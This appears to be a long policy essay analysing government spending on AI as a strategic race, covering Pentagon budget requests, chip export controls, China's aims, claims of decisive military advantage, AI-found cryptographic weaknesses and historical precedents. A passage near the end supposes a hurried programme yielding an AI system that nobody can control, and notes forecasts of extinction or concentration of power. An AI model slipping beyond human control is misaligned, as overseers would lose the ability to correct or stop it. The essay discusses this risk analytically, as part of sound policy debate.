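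The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy their own budget line in its request for 2026, at $13.4 billion. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $2.4 billion for craft on or under the sea, so nearly nine-tenths of the money was for vehicles.

Congress does not approve such a line as a whole, so it is hard to say how much the Pentagon got. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the 2026 request also counted $113.3 billion for defence that Congress had already provided in a law of July 2025. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress later added $3.7 billion for early-stage research, but that money covers hypersonic engines, new materials, sensors and other fields as well as AI.

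The next request was much larger. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) asked for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Part of this is for drones, including $14.4 billion for defending against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Another $46 billion is for AI, and would pay for data centres in the United States and abroad and for computers in containers that troops could take into the field. A further $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified.

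The two large items rest on different reasoning. When the Pentagon's budget chief, Jules Hurst, presented the request, he said that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the war in Ukraine had provided plenty of evidence for that. The case for the $46 billion is partly practical, because the armed services have been wasting money by buying processors in small, separate batches. But that is only a reason to buy together, so the case for such a large purchase depends on the claim that it will bring a lasting advantage over rivals.

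The AI item also appeared suddenly. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found no money for it in 2025 or 2026, and only $4.2 billion of the $46 billion in the tables for buying equipment. MeriTalk describes the full amount as paying for a multi-year effort. Adjusted for inflation, the $46 billion is more than the entire Manhattan Project cost.

All of the $102.5 billion depends on the $350 billion special bill that was also meant to pay for Golden Dome. Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes, and in mid-November President Trump was still urging them to do so (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). He expected any such bill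 that did pass to be smaller and to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Senators then had to choose which parts of the $350 billion to save. Their draft bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion of it into the normal budget. The bill provides $47.2 billion for munitions and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the year's fighting had exposed how small American munitions stocks were, and that "one-time infusions of cash" would not fix such problems.

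The Pentagon has said what else some of the money could buy, which backers of a new technology seldom do. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that in June the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if the special bill failed, the department would have to decide how many advanced conventional weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones. Under Kuo's theory, this kind of trade is risky, though drones have far more wartime evidence behind them than the British tank brigades had. The department began reorganising before it had the money. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to coordinate drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

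### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025, uses the Manhattan Project's prestige to promote civilian research. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In October 2026 the department began describing its grants as support for "Super Intelligence" in science. By then it counted 297 Genesis Mission projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

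In July the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that officials had by then picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Agencies can commit only money that Congress gives them, so the announcement did not mean $5 billion of new funding. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research. The grants are much smaller. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts October's main round at $159 million.

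Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. Both houses of Congress rejected the separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil said a shortage of money was limiting the mission, and he was lobbying Congress for more. Genesis takes a far smaller share of federal spending than the Manhattan Project did.

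### China, Europe and private money

China's state funds have invested heavily in AI companies, but over a long period. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives an estimate of $184 billion for government guidance funds, which invest public money alongside private capital. That averages about $8 billion a year, although spending was probably higher in the later years. In March 2025 Beijing also announced a venture fund intended to attract one trillion yuan over twenty years for AI, quantum technology and other fields, with much of the money to come from local governments and private investors.

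European governments have also described AI as a race, but with less emphasis on military victory. In Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories and said that the AI race was far from over. The money was part of a €200 billion plan that relied mostly on private investors. British ministers said they wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and justified their spending mainly by economic growth.

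In the United States, private investment is far larger than all of this government spending. According to Stanford HAI, American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion from private investors in 2025, whereas the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants in the twelve years to 2024. If Congress approved it, the Pentagon's $46 billion would be more than twice that federal total but only about a sixth of private investment in 2025. Stanford HAI also estimates that American private investment was 23 times China's, which implies about $12 billion for China. Adding the guidance funds' yearly average would bring China's total to only about $20 billion. These figures understate spending in both countries because they leave out much of what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own data centres.

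American spending on AI therefore differs from German military spending in 1942 and spending on the Manhattan Project, where the state paid for nearly everything. Most of the money at risk in American AI belongs to investors, many of whom expect to profit from selling AI to ordinary businesses whether or not it ever wins a war. The government supports AI companies in ways that hardly appear in its budget, such as faster permits, lighter regulation and limits on what their suppliers may sell to China.

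### Chip controls as a cost of the race

The limits on chip sales to China are the clearest example of an American policy based on racing. Until 2022, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in important technologies. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A month later, the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

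American companies lose sales because of the export controls. In 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, wrote off $4.5 billion after the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. This loss does not appear in the federal budget, but it was almost as large as everything the agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

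Washington has also applied the policy unevenly. In August 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. A government convinced that a lead of a few months could decide who controls the world would probably not give up part of that lead for a share of the revenue. The administration's defenders replied that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that their purchases would help Huawei catch up with Nvidia.

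Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also covered remote use. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Under the new rule, advanced chips need a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Nobody has yet had time to measure the cost, but it will fall largely on data-centre owners outside China, who lose customers and must check who their remaining customers are.

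The controls do seem to slow Chinese laboratories. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access completely. This is better evidence that r is above zero than anyone had for the V-2. But China has responded with its own programme, and in May 2024 it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), its third since 2014 and the largest. The first two funds came before the 2022 controls, so the controls can explain only part of this effort.

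### Whether China is running the same race

China has openly sought leadership in AI for years. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted core AI industries to be worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030. China is certainly in the race that Trump's Action Plan describes, which is for markets, standards and general technological strength.

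The commission and Aschenbrenner meant a different race, to build a machine that would let its owner dominate everyone else. There is much less evidence that China's government is in that race. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses, and in the same sentence the Politburo called for attention to its risks.

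Later Chinese policy has mostly concerned putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, though he also wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aimed for adoption of AI agents and smart devices by people and businesses to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covered factories, consumer goods, health care, public administration and scientific research, and set no date for AGI. These policies look much more like the adoption that Mitre described than a rush to build a decisive weapon.

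Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than these official targets. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main objective, and the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University warned that China was also pursuing general AI by other routes, including systems modelled on the brain. They said Americans who count only large language models could miss part of the effort.

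Chinese officials could also change course. Chips and data centres bought for factories and hospitals can train more powerful models, and the government could direct companies to pool them. A secret programme is also possible, and American analysts have been wrong before about what the Soviet Union was hiding. But a large programme would need a great deal of electricity and enormous numbers of chips, which China finds hard to get. The public evidence best fits a government that wants AI throughout its economy and companies that want AGI. This evidence justifies watching China closely, but it does not show that Beijing is already racing for a strategic monopoly.

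### Who gains from the claim

Several people who argued for a race had a financial stake in it. When Aschenbrenner published his essays, he had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who called for a Manhattan Project, was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. Schmidt had founded a company that makes military drones, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more drones in the United States. In January 2025 Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

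Companies also use the race to argue for rules they would want anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not freely use copyrighted works. Although the race is also used to argue for tighter controls, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used fear of China to argue for selling it more chips, saying that Chinese developers should depend on American technology.

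These companies have better access to Congress than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent, making it the largest group, while university researchers' share fell to 15 per cent. Officials also have an interest in a race, because it helps the Pentagon and the Energy Department ask for larger budgets.

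None of this makes the claim false. Company researchers may describe their technology's prospects optimistically because they benefit from doing so, but they also see new models before anyone else. Aschenbrenner might have started his fund because he believed his own forecast. A lawmaker in 1961 who ignored forecasts from every armed service with a stake in the missile gap would have missed the best one available, which came from the army and navy.

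## How well claims of decisive advantage from AI hold up

People who stand to profit from an AI race may still be right that AI will give one state a decisive advantage. That claim combines several predictions, which are easier to check separately. For the claim to hold, AI must be able to do something of great military value, and a state must be able to use that ability on a large scale. The state's lead must last long enough to exploit, and its rivals must have no effective way to counter it in the meantime. If a rival has nuclear weapons, the advantage must also keep the rival from using them.

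The claim is true only if all five parts are true, so its probability is found by multiplying the chance of each part, assuming the earlier parts have come true. If those chances were 90, 70, 50, 40 and 10 per cent, to use invented figures, the whole claim would have a chance of about 1.3 per cent. This method can mislead, because almost any prediction looks unlikely once someone divides it into enough parts. One cause may also bring about several parts together. For instance, an AI that invented a new weapon might also plan its production and foresee the rival's response. If each part had a 90 per cent chance, the whole claim would have a chance of 59 per cent.

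Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of racing also tend to conflate other questions. An AI that lets a superpower dominate the world may be possible in principle, but the United States may not be able to build it soon enough to justify the cost. Even if it could, racing might not be its best choice, because China would respond.

### Why AI might be different

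The best argument that AI differs from earlier weapons such as the V-2 is that it may speed up its own development. An AI that does research could help build a better AI, which would then speed up the next round of research.

How far AI can speed up its own development depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI systems doing AI research need twelve months to double their own speed. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, they finish it in six months and the one after in three, and in theory all the later doublings would finish within two years of the start. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes twelve months. Chip shortages or slow experiments could slow them further. Mateusz notes that nobody knows what conditions the process needs or where it would stop.

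Software is also quick to copy. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company whose next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Each V-2 took thousands of hours of labour to build, whereas copying a program takes almost none. But the copies need chips to run on, and those have to be made in factories.

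Some capabilities have arrived sooner than many experts expected. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains widely varying forecasts. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect it before the 2030s. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

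Events since then have favoured the shorter forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

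The rail gun and Reagan's missile shield failed largely because the technology did not work well enough. AI companies have recently kept technical promises that sounded just as bold, so past failures of other technologies are a weak reason to dismiss the first part of the claim, that the technology will work. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each attempt and the work is done once a correct proof is found. A computer cannot check a military plan in this way, and an enemy will try to make the plan fail.

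### From a working model to a working force

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, wrote the collection's main case against the claim. He points out that a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would still need factories. Officers would then have to settle thousands of details of training, supply and command, often with colleagues who wanted something else. He suspects that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, and that this would depend on the state's government at least as much as on its AI.

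Software that improves existing equipment can avoid some of this delay. Lin compares it to the shipping container, a plain steel box that transformed trade by giving ships, cranes and lorries a common standard. American forces already use AI to help missile-warning satellites detect launches earlier and track them for longer, and to predict which parts will fail on more than 3,000 air force aircraft. A new radar warning receiver on a fighter uses AI to identify threats faster than older receivers can. These improvements are useful, but none would settle a war. Lin's evidence for the satellite and maintenance software comes from companies with a commercial interest in it.

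The war in Ukraine provides much firmer evidence, but more of it concerns cheap drones than AI. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes soldiers using consumer camera drones to watch the enemy, direct artillery and drop grenades. Ukraine also attacked Russian guns with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by looking through the drone's camera. Both kinds of drone can work without AI, so their success does not show what AI added.

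Companies that sell military software still see the war as support for their approach, because much of Ukraine's gain came from connecting ordinary drones to ordinary guns. According to Lin, critics reply that Ukraine also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators, which a software company cannot easily provide. Drones helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance, but they did not bring either side a quick victory. By Fearon's account, they also helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, which shows that a new technology can win territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons.

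Older tests of military AI went badly. In one that journalists reported in 2021, engineers had trained a program on sensor images of a single missile, taken from an angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but gave its wrong answers a confidence of 90 per cent. A squad of marines evaded a different system by turning somersaults, hiding under cardboard boxes and holding a small tree in front of themselves. These programs had learned from narrow data, and their failures are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. The failures are still a good reason to test a new system in conditions that its designers did not choose.

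### How long a lead lasts

A lead is useful only from the day a state fields its new capability until the day its rival can answer it. Let F be the number of months the leader needs to field the capability. Let S be the months before the rival learns of it and starts to respond, and A the months the response then takes. The lead is useful for

S + A − F

months. The figures in the table are invented.

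| Capability | S | A | F | Useful months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new aircraft that the rival soon hears about | 6 | 24 | 36 | none |
| Software that stays secret for a year | 12 | 24 | 1 | 35 |
| The same software, when the rival is already improving its defences | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The table shows why software makes the claim more plausible. The leader can use the software almost at once, while the rival may take years to replace vulnerable equipment. But spies can steal software more easily than a fleet of aircraft, and another laboratory may discover the same thing independently.

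Faster research changes the calculation less than one might think, because weapons still have to be built. If AI made the leader's research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would yield five years of ordinary progress. But if the rival got the same AI six months later, the leader would have had only those six months to turn its designs into weapons. The designs would be of little use in a war if factories needed two years to build the weapons.

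Nobody has a good general measure of how long AI leads last, but American officials have already overestimated one. Many of them assumed that China could not build a competitive model without the best chips, until DeepSeek released R1 in 2025. Its engineers had tailored their software to the weaker chips they could get. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that the release shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in published papers and patents. R1 showed that the American lead was smaller than officials thought, which they could have learned by asking those researchers. It did not show that China had taken the lead or that chip controls had no effect.

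### Why nuclear weapons are hard to cancel

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons transformed relations between states because a government can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The thousands of extra warheads the United States has do not remove that danger, and neither would an AI that made America far richer or gave it the best drones in the world.

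He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, whose outcome depends on size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Destroying them before launch would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even the 99 per cent would be a guess, because no state can rehearse such an attack. If the true figure were 95 per cent, the chance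 of complete success would be well under 1 per cent.

Fearon also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too complex for any computer. The defender can use decoys to make this even harder.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. A state can make its missiles change course at random, add decoys or build more missiles. It can also use other delivery systems. Russia, for example, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead. A desperate government might even hide small bombs in its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon notes that smugglers get large quantities of drugs past border guards, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

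### What no intelligence could do

Fearon thinks some things would be beyond any intelligence, however great. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose between two plans by tossing a coin in private, it could not know the result before he gave the order. It could not reliably predict whether there would be a war in a particular year, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. It also could not reconcile everyone's wishes, because under Arrow's theorem in economics, no method of combining people's preferences can meet even a few modest conditions.

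These limits are real, but they rule out less than they seem to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined a state that could find every submarine. Choosing a submarine's course at random makes its next move unpredictable, but good enough sensors could still find where it is now. Geist's argument about complexity has a similar gap. Even if a problem is too hard to solve exactly in every case, an attacker may need only a good approximate answer in one.

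An attacker could also test more than Fearon suggests. Its navy could follow a rival's submarines for a year and count how often it lost track of one, which would be much better evidence than a simulation. But it could not practise destroying them all at once or find out what the rival would do when the attack began.

Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. He describes many ways a rival could protect its weapons, but some would take years, and Aschenbrenner expected AI to fit a decade of progress into one year. Fearon accepts that AI could, for a while, make a first strike more likely to succeed. He doubts that many leaders would risk their cities on those odds, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

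AI might also make a state dominant without disarming its rivals. Mueller notes that advocates expect it to bring explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's politics, as well as better attack and defence. A government could hardly threaten nuclear war over lost markets or voters misled by false stories, so Fearon's argument is strongest when a nuclear state's survival is at stake. He grants that AI could help a state take less important territory or defeat countries without nuclear weapons, which most countries lack. That would be an enormous advantage, though less than the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition.

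Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders. But he compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go, because a believer can answer every objection by giving the AI another power. He adds that it would make little sense to race for such powers, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. These are good reasons not to base a budget on an AI with unlimited abilities, but they do not prove that mass persuasion of this kind is impossible.

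### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery allows a more concrete test. Encryption protects payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

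The discovery was not a complete surprise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July its researchers had used Claude to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in service. The December findings are more serious because they concern algorithms that people use now. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed this and called the discovery new and valid.

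Outsiders do not know how bad the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key encryption now in use, was at risk (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance (cited in Bloomingbit, 2026).

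| Part of the claim | Evidence from this case |
|---|---|
| A valuable capability exists | Yes, though its full extent is secret |
| A state can use it on a large scale | Unknown, because nobody has said how much computing an attack needs |
| The lead lasts | Doubtful, because two companies made such discoveries separately |
| Rivals have no answer | No, because newer standards do not share the weaknesses |
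| It overcomes nuclear deterrence | No evidence that it does |

Suppose instead that one state had found the weaknesses alone and kept them secret. If attacks were practical, it could have read many of its rivals' messages, including old ones it had copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption would not protect what they had already copied, and some secrets stay valuable for decades. If the flaws also let the state forge digital signatures, it might have disguised hostile programs as routine software updates, which would come closer to Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" than reading messages would.

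The secret might have stayed useful for years, because organisations replace encryption slowly. Earlier in 2026, an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies to adopt the new standards from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Even the faster schedule leaves some old systems in use for several years. In the formula for a useful lead, A is large and F may be small, so this is one of the better examples for believers in decisive advantage.

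The secret would also have been hard to keep. Two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. They also said that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. If there were an even chance each year that somebody else would find the flaw, the chance of keeping it secret for three years would be one in eight. Using the stolen information could also reveal the secret, since a rival that kept losing its advantage in negotiations or battles might suspect that its codes had been broken.

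The state would have had the same weaknesses in its own networks. Warning its companies and ministries would have alerted its rivals, but staying silent would have left those networks exposed to anyone else who found the flaws. The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December without giving details. Because the companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, outsiders cannot tell how long American agencies knew about the flaws before then.

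Defenders were lucky that a replacement already existed, and that governments and companies had started switching to it years earlier because they feared quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had said that AI could not have become good at breaking codes at a better time, as long as it did not undermine all the hard problems that encryption needs. Just before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate result that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The result poses no practical threat, but Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run.

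Breaking ordinary encryption would not disarm a nuclear power. Fearon suggested protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The December discovery is a reason not to rely on encryption alone. But if each code is truly random, secret, the same length as the message, and used only once, no advance in mathematics will help an interceptor learn the content. A spy might still work out where launchers were from less protected messages about fuel or repairs. That would be valuable, but the attacker would still have to destroy every launcher.

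Defending against a cyber weapon may also take far more people than building it. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their letter, the companies singled out hospitals and water plants, which often lack the money and staff to replace old equipment quickly. A state with a lead in AI could do these places serious harm before they caught up, even if its lead would not let it control a rival.

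### When the belief itself is dangerous

Belief in a decisive advantage can cause a war even if the advantage is not real. Mueller argues that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it believed the rival was about to become unbeatable. It could bomb data centres or use sabotage, cyberattacks or the assassination of researchers. He compares this to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse.

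A government might also attack because it wrongly believed it was ahead. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* gives several examples of leaders who expected new technology to bring a quick victory. In 1914 Germany trusted its railways and modern weapons to defeat France rapidly, and in 2003 the American government had similar hopes for precision bombing in Iraq. Because these examples were selected from wars that went badly, they do not show how often such confidence is mistaken, and the article notes that quick victories do happen. But a government that goes to war wrongly expecting one cannot undo the decision.

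Mueller does not think a war over AI is likely, because states usually avoid wars that would obviously do them great harm. China might also prefer to let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy them and put them to use faster. He worries more about small, secret attacks, since the attacker may expect to escape blame. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for it. However, companies and investors influence what people expect from AI more than the government does, and they have good reasons to exaggerate.

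Kreps also worries about misjudgement, but concludes that AI development should go faster. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. A shorter period would give them less time to make mistakes, provided they could follow one another's progress through published tests and chip and electricity use. She also hopes AGI will help leaders in a crisis by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

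Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She compares the present uncertainty to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly misread each other. But the atomic bomb already existed when those years began, so its arrival did not end the confusion. Satellite photographs did much more to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap than building missiles faster. A state that expects AGI to be decisive has a strong reason to hide its progress. She recognises this problem and suggests building trust through small steps that each side can check.

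Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it encourages companies to cut corners. He says that in about 2023 companies sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported only a few days to a few weeks of outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. If Brundage is right, Kreps's faster race would make accidents more likely even if it made rivals easier to understand.

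### Signs to look for

A claim of decisive advantage is more credible when its backers say exactly what the AI will do, against whom and by when. Lin recommends that officials set a period for judging any weapons programme, and points at which they will stop funding it if it falls short. He also wants independent experts to look for flaws from the start. A claim that AI will bring "dominance" at some unspecified time can't be tested this way, so it gives a government little reason to spend money now.

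Evidence that outsiders can check deserves much more weight than a company's description of its own model. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it made an attack faster without completing one. A computer can confirm the proof of such a result, but an expert must still check that the theorem expresses the intended claim. Military systems rarely allow a test as simple as recovering a key. The nearest equivalent is a trial against skilled opponents who know about the system and can change their methods during the trial.

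The time it takes another laboratory to repeat a breakthrough would show whether leads are growing. If that time grew from months to years while rivals were trying hard to catch up, the claim of decisive advantage would be considerably stronger. It would also be stronger if each improvement in AI research took less time than the last without a matching increase in chips. Another surprise like DeepSeek, or a second laboratory finding the same flaw within weeks, would count against it.

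Rivals' actions are harder to interpret. Fearon mentions a suggestion that nuclear powers could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, if AI made them easy to find in the oceans. A government that did this would plainly be afraid, but its fear might be as mistaken as the American fear of Soviet bombers in 1955. A navy could get better evidence by using AI to search for its own submarines. If they could no longer stay hidden for more than a few days, even when their crews knew about the search and used decoys, Fearon's case would be seriously weakened.

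## What past weapons programmes suggest for public spending on AI

Governments must set budgets before most of these signs appear, so officials look for precedents, and their favourite is the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The V-2 could be just as misleading a precedent, because AI differs from a rocket in several ways that affect whether a government should fund it.

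### How AI differs from a rocket

Under the funding rule, a failed AI project keeps some value because AI has civilian uses. A data centre built to plan air strikes could later help to design medicines, whereas Germany had no other use for the V-2 when it failed to change the war. But the data centre's value shrinks quickly as newer chips make older ones uneconomic, and a government that mainly wants better medicines can pay for those directly.

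Private investors provide most of the money for AI, so the public loses less if the technology disappoints, but each public dollar also adds less. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a way to decide where state involvement is still needed. It multiplies a technology's importance by how much firms and armed services would neglect it if left alone, and by how much of its benefit stays at home instead of reaching rival countries. Because the factors multiply, there is little case for state involvement in even a very important technology if firms already invest enough in it.

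AI companies have strong reasons to build more capable models, but much less reason to replace a hospital's old computers or pay for safety research that would help their competitors. Safety research does badly on the last factor, because it would benefit China as well as the United States. But Ding and Dafoe accept that such work may still deserve public money, since a country can benefit from it without getting ahead of other countries.

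Software is far cheaper to test than rockets. German engineers used up thousands of rockets trying to make the V-2 work, while a developer can put a model through thousands of trials in a day and change it overnight. This makes it much easier to buy AI in stages, but also easier to collect impressive test results that are a poor guide to how a model would perform in a war.

AI spreads quickly, which weakens the case for spending heavily to get a breakthrough first. A state that pays for one may have it to itself for only a few months, and states that fall behind can often copy or buy what they missed.

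The remaining difference is that a failed AI programme could do more damage than a failed rocket. The V-2 programme killed thousands of prisoners, but when the rocket itself failed, Germany mostly lost materials and time. A hurried AI programme might produce a system that causes serious accidents or that nobody can control. The AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that the race to build AI smarter than people would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and its *AI 2040* now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. That prediction is a forecast, not a finding, and the history of rockets and bombers can't be used to quantify the risk. But the possible loss is so large that spending decisions should take even a small increase in its probability into account.

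### Electricity as a precedent

Electricity may be a better guide to public spending on AI than any weapon. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe describe how general-purpose technologies like electricity change military power. Such a technology keeps improving, comes to have many different uses, and is beneficial mainly when other technologies are adapted to it. Nuclear weapons and submarines do not meet this definition because each has only a few uses.

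The electrification of factories shows why the benefits of a new technology take so long to arrive. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and kept the same shafts and belts, saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly. Electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s.

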